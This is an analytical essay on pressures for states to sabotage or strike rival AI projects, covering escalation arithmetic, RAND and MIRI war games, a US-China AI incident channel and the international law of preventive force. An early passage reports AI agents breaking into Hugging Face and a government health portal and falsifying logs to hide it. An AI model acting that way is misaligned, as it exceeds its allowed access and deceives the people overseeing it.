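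How a government interprets an intrusion into its networks depends heavily on when it discovers it. Suppose a rival about to start a war would be inside the government's network 90 percent of the time, and a rival that was only spying would be there half the time. In a calm year, the government might put the chance of imminent war at 2 percent, and finding the intruder would raise that to about 3.5 percent. During a crisis over Taiwan, it might start at 30 percent, and the same discovery would raise that to 44 percent. Covert sabotage is therefore much more dangerous during a crisis, which is also when a government is most likely to want to slow its rival.

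AI systems can now cause such an alarm without any government's involvement. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia, an American ally, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the portal had belonged to China's military, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

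### Striking before a rival hardens or finishes

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects were well defended, rivals would have only missiles to threaten them with. For example, suppose an attacker gains 10 by stopping a rival's project. It loses 1 by launching a cyberattack, counting the risk of retaliation, and 5 by launching a missile strike.

| The developer's defenses | Cyberattack succeeds | Missile strike succeeds | Value of cyberattack | Value of missile strike | Best choice |
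|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 70% | 4 | 2 | Cyberattack |
| Strong against hackers only | 5% | 70% | −0.5 | 2 | Missile strike |
| Strong against hackers and missiles | 5% | 30% | −0.5 | −2 | No attack |

In this example, better cybersecurity shifts the threat from hacking to bombing unless the developer also protects its data centers from missiles, such as by spreading them out. This is roughly where critics and defenders of MAIM disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to stay in the first row, where hacking still works. Frelinger and Mueller, RAND researchers who want a more resilient American AI industry, want to reach the third, where both software and data centers are protected. Getting there means passing through the second, because a company can fix its software in months but needs years to build new sites. During those years, a rival may conclude that it must attack now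 or lose the chance.

Companies will probably end up in the second row whatever strategists advise, because they need protection from ordinary thieves. A government that wants resilience would do better to disperse the sites first, or at least at the same time, though that costs more and slows training.

A nearly finished project creates similar pressure. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them builds AGI. Such agreements rely on the threat of later punishment, and as AGI approaches there is less time to carry it out.

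Suppose cheating is worth 6 units, the chance of getting caught is 80 percent, and a caught cheater loses 1 unit a month in trade and other benefits until AGI arrives. The expected penalty is 9.6 units with 12 months left, which outweighs the gain from cheating, but only 2.4 units with three months left, which does not. The other state can make the same calculation, so it may see force as the only penalty that still works. The RAND researchers recommend setting up penalties that would continue after AGI arrives, and doing so early, while ordinary punishment can still enforce them. One possibility would be a share in the benefits of AGI that a cheater would forfeit.

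### Striking first for fear of being struck

The pressures above lead to preventive attacks, but fear of being attacked can also lead to preemptive ones. In the extreme case, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each side might attack only because it thinks the other might.

Suppose a state would lose 10 units if it were struck first, 4 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. It does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent. Two governments that each put the chance at 35 percent would both hold back, but a single scare could push either of them over the threshold. Each grows more nervous if it knows the other is also near its threshold. If backups and spare sites cut the loss from being struck first to 5, the threshold would rise to 80 percent, which is a strong argument for resilience.

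But the example assumes that striking first protects the attacker, which is doubtful for AI projects. Unlike a strike on an enemy's missiles, a strike on its data center doesn't reduce its ability to hit back. The enemy still has its missiles, bombers and hackers, and now has a reason to use them against the attacker's data centers. Fear of such an attack is therefore a weak reason to strike first.

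The argument is stronger if AI systems carry out the attacks. A data center running thousands of copies of a model that can break into well-defended networks is a weapon as well as a factory, and destroying it could prevent a cyberattack. OpenAI already treats its Astra model's hacking abilities as critical under its safety policy, but one company's rating doesn't show that a data center running the model could disarm a country.

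Fear can also come from exaggerated expectations about AI. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Frelinger warned that because the competition is over expectations about the future, governments may misunderstand one another and act unpredictably on "self-induced fears". Mueller blamed the idea of a winner-takes-all race, in which one state dominates the world after crossing some threshold. If leaders stopped believing that, losing the race would look less terrible, and both preventive and preemptive attacks would look less attractive.

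### Attacks on countries that host the sites

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged American property in countries that had not attacked Iran. Sites like these may tempt an attacker because it can hurt the United States without hitting American soil. But such an attack also brings in the host government, which has its own air defenses and alliances, must answer to its own public, and may not know what the company was training there.

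Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Washington believed that a dangerous Chinese project was running in Southeast Asia, it could ask the host country to close the data center, which would be much safer than attacking it. A host that refused would be in the position of a holdout, even if it had no AI ambitions of its own.

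The most dangerous countries to attack would be those that make chips or chipmaking equipment. ASML is based in the Netherlands, a NATO member, so an armed attack on the company's factory could bring the whole alliance into the war. TSMC's most advanced chip plants are in Taiwan. China would lose less than the United States if they stopped working, because US export rules already deny it most of their best AI chips. If China expected to lose the AI race, it might therefore see the plants as its best target, even though it claims Taiwan as its own territory and would be destroying one of the island's most valuable assets. Any attack on Taiwan could start the US-China war that American planners have worried about for decades. In *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues combine strategic theory with historical cases to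 imagine how such a war could lead China to use nuclear weapons first.

### RAND's critique of MAIM and the replies

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published on 13 March 2025, assesses the MAIM proposal, which had come out days earlier. Mueller had also led the RAND study *Striking First*. The commentary deals mainly with the analogy between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. It is also the source of the objection that a government loses about as much by halting a project as it would if rivals sabotaged it.

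If threats to sabotage AI projects often failed to deter rivals, they would make war more likely. A state that had openly promised to sabotage any bid for superintelligence would have to carry out the threat or back down publicly. Quiet pressure would leave it more room to retreat.

The three also called the policy unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. That may be a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't reduce the risk of escalation, because the target of an attack will act on its own view of who the aggressor is. China would be unlikely to accept that an American cyberattack on a Chinese company was defensive.

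In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach is less dangerous if it works, but it depends on each government believing the other's promises, which the commitment problem makes difficult. Patell and Guest's proposals for demonstrating restraint face the same difficulty.

Most sabotage stays below open conflict, as defenders of MAIM can point out. Stuxnet and the later explosions at Natanz did not start a war, and neither did years of hacking between the United States and China. These cases are good evidence about limited sabotage, but not about attacks severe enough to keep a superpower from building superintelligence. Stuxnet probably set back Iran's production by a few months, and nobody thought those months would decide the balance of power. A cyberattack that stopped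 a superpower's project would do far more harm, and one mild enough to ignore would probably not stop it.

Defenders also argue that a known escalation ladder reduces surprise. Iran's pre-announced attack on the base in Qatar supports this argument, since a ceasefire followed the next day. But a ladder works only if both sides rank the steps the same way. The United States might regard corrupting a training run as less serious than bombing a building, while China might consider both an attack on its national future.

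The most general reply is that an AI race without declared threats of sabotage may be riskier. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so declared threats should at least make it more predictable. If declaring threats makes attacks more likely, it lowers the risk of war only if it reduces the chance that each attack escalates by a larger factor. For example, if an undeclared race carried a 10 percent chance that one side attacks, and half of such attacks led to war, the risk of war would be 5 percent. If declared threats doubled the chance of an attack but only one attack in five led to war, the risk would fall to 4 percent. If one in three did, it would rise to almost 7 percent. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these figures. An unchecked race could also end in disaster without a war.

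### What scenario exercises can show

Since nobody has attacked a frontier AI project, researchers use role-playing exercises to study the decision to do so. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants face a sudden national security crisis that also signals how AI is developing. Someone playing the national security advisor leads them in discussing what the crisis means and how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Another paper titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with participants acting as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president.

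RAND used this kind of exercise to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer attacks in 1995. In the later version, described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, Iran came into conflict with the United States and its allies over Saudi Arabia around the year 2000. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months, changing it each time, and concluded that the United States had no adequate way to distinguish a strategic cyberattack from spying or an accident. Such exercises are good at identifying missing capabilities, and this finding is still relevant three decades later.

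RAND's newer game, Breakwater, is the closest to the subject. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take, and what calms or worsens the competition. The designers call what they learned from the early games "initial observations and hypotheses". That caution is justified, because games of this kind can suggest causes to look for but are played too few times to measure how often those causes operate.

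If none of four games ended in war, the true chance of war in such a game could still be as high as 53 percent, because at that rate four games in a row would end peacefully about one time in twenty. More games would narrow the range, but they would only measure how these players behaved under these rules. The same limit applies to MIRI's tabletop games on sabotage.

A war game's results also depend on who plays. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. Elected officials bring political instincts that analysts lack, and they might face the real decision. But no player loses a city by choosing badly, so a game may make both sides bolder than they would be in a crisis. Schelling defended games on more modest grounds, pointing out that nobody can list the things that would never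 occur to them, but another player may think of them.

### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the channel and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

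On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still setting up the channel so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such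 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

A good precedent for the accidental cases is the 1971 agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union would notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar notice about an escaped AI agent might prevent the kind of misunderstanding that the Hugging Face incident could have caused if the victim had been Chinese.

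A channel would do much less about deliberate sabotage. A government that has corrupted a rival's training run has no reason to report it, and the rival would have little reason to believe a denial. The saboteur could even use the channel to blame the damage on a runaway agent. Investigators from both countries could check that claim against the company's logs, but those logs are very sensitive, and Triolo noted that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

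China has also refused to use crisis lines when it was angry. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before they need to. Routine calls about minor incidents would help build that habit and give each side some idea of what a truthful report from the other looks like.

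After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The understanding extends a 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Keeping people in charge would reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but a person deciding whether to attack a rival's data center could still misread an intrusion or believe that time was running out.

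## What international law allows

A leader who attacks a rival's data center because time seems to be running out would need a legal justification. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Unless the Security Council authorizes an attack, the only accepted exception is self-defense, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Other states may help the victim, which is called collective self-defense. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, also requires force used in self-defense to be necessary and proportionate.

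### How close an attack has to be

The usual test of necessity comes from an incident in 1837, when a British-led force crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Under this test, a state may strike first only if an attack is imminent and nothing short of force can stop it.

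Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter, which mentions only an attack that "occurs", permits force before an attack. Strict readers allow force only once an attack has begun. The United States and many other governments also accept anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an imminent attack. A minority would let a state strike at a threat that might mature much later, especially a threat to its existence. This classification comes from the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who says most international lawyers find the last position "legally untenable", according to Middle East Eye.

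Israel, Britain and Australia have promoted a looser idea of imminence, in which a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack. Terry Gill, a professor emeritus of military law, is also fairly flexible about timing in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), but he requires persuasive evidence that the enemy could soon mount a serious attack, that it has taken concrete steps toward one, and that nothing else would prevent it. An enrichment plant is at most evidence of the first condition. In June 2025 Israel may well have been about to lose its best chance to bomb Iran's plants, since Iran could repair its air defenses. But the chance to destroy a capability can pass years before an attack, or without one ever coming.

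### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council (1981) adopted Resolution 487 by 15 votes to none. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of attack and to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", but it didn't set an amount or impose sanctions.

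The United States voted in favor, explaining that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another was not a sufficient reason to attack it, as Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, recounts in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). Even in 2003, when US strategy openly embraced "preemption", the US legal case for invading Iraq rested on breaches of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

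Israel's 2007 raid on Syria drew little protest, but that is weak evidence of a new rule allowing such strikes. Israel didn't admit the attack, so it offered no legal argument for it. Gill points out that silence, or an expression of "understanding", doesn't show that states believe an act is lawful. The ban on force is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any new exception would need acceptance from nearly all states.

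### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

Israel's UN ambassador called the June 2025 attack a "preventative strike", a kind most lawyers consider unlawful, according to *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*. *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran* (Orakhelashvili, 2025) describes Israel's letter to the Security Council as "rather sparse on legal detail", so the attack's defenders supplied much of the argument. Some called it anticipatory self-defense. Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, thought it failed the test of imminence but was lawful as part of Israel's response to an armed attack under way since October 2023, in which Iran took part through groups it supported.

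That argument depends on how closely Iran was involved. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that arming a group, or giving it logistical help, is not itself an armed attack by the supplier. Iran had also fired on Israel directly in April and October 2024, but both times after Israeli strikes on Iranian targets or allies. Shany and Cohen concede in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) that the ceasefires and the damage to Iran's nuclear program had made the argument harder to make by 2026.

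In *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the U.S. State Department's legal adviser argued that an armed conflict with Iran had continued since at least June 2025. On this view, the United States didn't have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent in February, and the memo says it does not rely on imminence.

Finucane replies in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) that Trump himself had declared the 2025 war's "Official END". He also thinks the memo confuses the law on how states fight, which applies for as long as a conflict lasts, with the law on whether they may use force at all. Russia had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but nobody thinks this made its 2022 invasion lawful. Finucane's objection seems decisive, since otherwise any two states that had once exchanged fire could resume bombing without a new reason.

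A footnote in the memo matters more for the future. It argues that a state should not have to wait until a hostile state has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has a weapon. This goes well beyond the American position of 1981, though the memo's main argument doesn't depend on the footnote.

Iran claimed self-defense under Article 51 for its own attacks. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania rejects this, calling Iran's counterattacks unlawful reprisals because Iran could not reasonably expect them to make it safer. That is a demanding standard for a country under bombardment. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain are harder to defend, because neither country had attacked it.

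### A change in the law or in politics

Governments were more forgiving of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 than they had been in 1981. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said that "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Spain and Italy rejected its legality, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. In March the Security Council voted 13 to none to condemn Iran's strikes on its neighbors, without mentioning the American and Israeli strikes (JNS 2026, an opinion piece defending the war).

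Shany and Cohen suggest two explanations. States may be treating the war as "illegal but legitimate", as many treated NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, or they may be reviving a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation. Shany and Cohen think that right is open to abuse, but fear it will return if the Security Council can't deal with threats to a state's existence.

Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) argues that breaking a rule can help create a new one only if the new rule is open to all states. Neither attacker proposed such a rule or asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for support. A general right to bomb a hostile state's nuclear facilities would presumably have let Iran bomb Israel's.

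The statements from Europe also suggest that politics changed more than law. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with international norms but was justified. By excusing a breach, he implied that the rule still exists. But a rule restrains powerful states less when they can break it without penalty, even if it remains law.

### Nuclear sites in wartime

Once fighting starts, the laws of war bind both sides equally. With narrow exceptions, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) bars attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even as military targets, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The article covers a power station such as Bushehr but not an enrichment plant such as Natanz or a research reactor such as Osirak. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, so customary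 law governs their attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads that law as requiring particular care around the sites Article 56 lists.

The IAEA's members have gone further in their resolutions. In 1981 their General Conference called the Osirak raid an attack on the agency and its safeguards, and suspended assistance to Israel, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*. Conference resolutions of 1985 and 1990 declared that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, and the 1990 resolution covered sites under construction. These resolutions don't bind governments, which can also argue that a particular site is not peaceful. In September 2025 Iran, China, Russia and others proposed a new resolution, but Iran withdrew it before a vote after the United States lobbied against it.

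An agreement in force since 1991 prohibits India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations, and the two countries exchange lists of these sites every January. No treaty protects data centers in this way, though a register of AI chips could serve the same purpose as those lists.

### Sabotage and threats against AI projects

No treaty defines when a cyberattack counts as force. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center, compares an operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. By that standard, an operation that physically damages equipment is a use of force, so Stuxnet probably was one. The experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack, the more serious category that permits force in response. The United States does not distinguish between the two and claims a right of self-defense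 against any unlawful use of force.

This table applies these rules to the lower and middle steps of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a victim may use to make the offender stop.

| Step | Probable legal status | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a developer | No general ban in peacetime | Prosecute, expel diplomats, impose sanctions |
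| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Disputed; may violate sovereignty or the ban on coercive interference | Countermeasures short of force |
| Hacking that wrecks chips or cooling equipment | Use of force; perhaps an armed attack | Countermeasures, and force if it was an armed attack |
| Missile strike on a data center | Almost certainly an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force, with help from allies |

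The law is least settled for the second row. A corrupted training run could cost its owner hundreds of millions of dollars without damaging any machine. France has said that a cyber operation without physical effects may count as a use of force, but few other states have taken that position.

Article 2(4) also bans threats of force, which complicates the legal case for MAIM. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Nuclear deterrence can pass this test because it threatens force in reply to an attack, but MAIM would threaten missile strikes on a state that had attacked nobody. A government could lawfully warn of export bans or other peaceful pressure, but these measures are the least likely to stop a determined rival.

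### When a data center is a lawful target

In wartime, a data center is a civilian object, which nobody may deliberately attack, unless it qualifies as a military objective. To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to the strikes of March 2026. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough to make a data center a military objective, because the building itself must serve military operations or be certain to do so. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. Iranian state media said Iran struck the sites "to identify" their military role, but an attacker must identify that role before striking.

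Many buildings hold both military and civilian servers. In the American and Israeli view, military use makes the entire building a target, and the attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian machines inside. The ICRC would count that loss in judging whether the harm is excessive, and might require a cyberattack on the military servers instead if one would work. Under both views, injuries and damage outside the building count. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data, such as bank records or medical files in a bombed server hall, counts as damage.

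A half-trained model that no army uses is a poor legal target, even during a war, because its military value is speculative until someone plans a military use for it. Once the model is in military service, the site that trained it is no longer a legal target merely for having done so, because destroying the site would not disrupt operations. A site that still runs the model for an army would be a legal target.

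Governments could reduce the overlap between AI computing and civilian services. Scher and colleagues propose that states keep AI chips apart from other computers to make inspection easier, which would also leave fewer civilian services in a targeted building. They add that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities, though this would weaken the sites' protection. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armies may depend on servers in neutral countries, which would tempt their enemies to widen a war.

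### Whether superintelligence could be an imminent attack

Building superintelligence is not an armed attack, and a developer may have no wish to harm anyone. A strike to stop the project would fail Gill's test unless the attacking state could show a plan to use the system against it. If the fear is loss of control, nobody is planning an attack. The Caroline test concerns how imminent an attack is, not expected harm, so even a 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't satisfy it.

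The State Department's footnote contains the best counterargument. If a finished AI system could disable rivals' defenses without warning, their last chance to resist would come before there was any sign of an attack. In 2004, a panel convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan answered a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction. It said a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to act, there would still be time for negotiation and deterrence. That reply is less convincing for a project that might succeed within weeks. But the footnote concerns a regime that had for decades threatened to destroy Israel. Without that history, the same reasoning would let any state bomb a leading AI company because it feared what the company might build.

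A state might instead plead necessity, a doctrine that can excuse a breach of international law when the breach is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Necessity cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, so it would not cover a missile strike. It might cover sabotage that falls short of force, though the state would have to show that the peril was real and that sabotage was the only way to avert it.

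Gill also describes cases, such as the US naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, in which states tolerated the use of force without a clear legal basis. He argues that negotiation was unlikely to succeed in those cases and that the force used was no greater than the emergency required. A single strike on an almost empty data center after talks had failed might be tolerated for the same reasons. Other states would make that judgment on political grounds, and the attacker would learn the outcome only after the strike.

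### Whether a treaty could permit strikes

A government can consent to foreign force on its territory, as many have done by inviting an ally to fight rebels. Whether it can consent in advance is less certain. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after its assembly decides to. MIRI's draft treaty would let a single member decide to attack. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

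The main difficulty arises when a state signs and later objects to an attack. If the attack is lawful only because the state consented, its objection at the time should arguably count for more than its earlier signature. A defender of the draft could answer that a promise is worthless if a state can cancel it on the day of enforcement. Neither position is settled law. The draft's legal case would be stronger if members consented to specific measures at declared sites. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in such sites partly because other members could disable them more easily. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would be legally safer because a state that agreed to a remote shutdown would not be consenting to an attack.

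Threats could also undermine an inspection agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues would use threats as leverage for inspections. If those threats included missile strikes, a government that signed under pressure could later argue that the treaty never bound it.

A treaty wouldn't make it lawful to attack a state that never joined it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The members could promise not to punish one another for attacking a holdout, but they couldn't waive the holdout's rights under the UN Charter. It could lawfully defend itself, and any country outside the treaty could lawfully help it. To bind the holdout, the members would need a Security Council decision, which the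 United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto.
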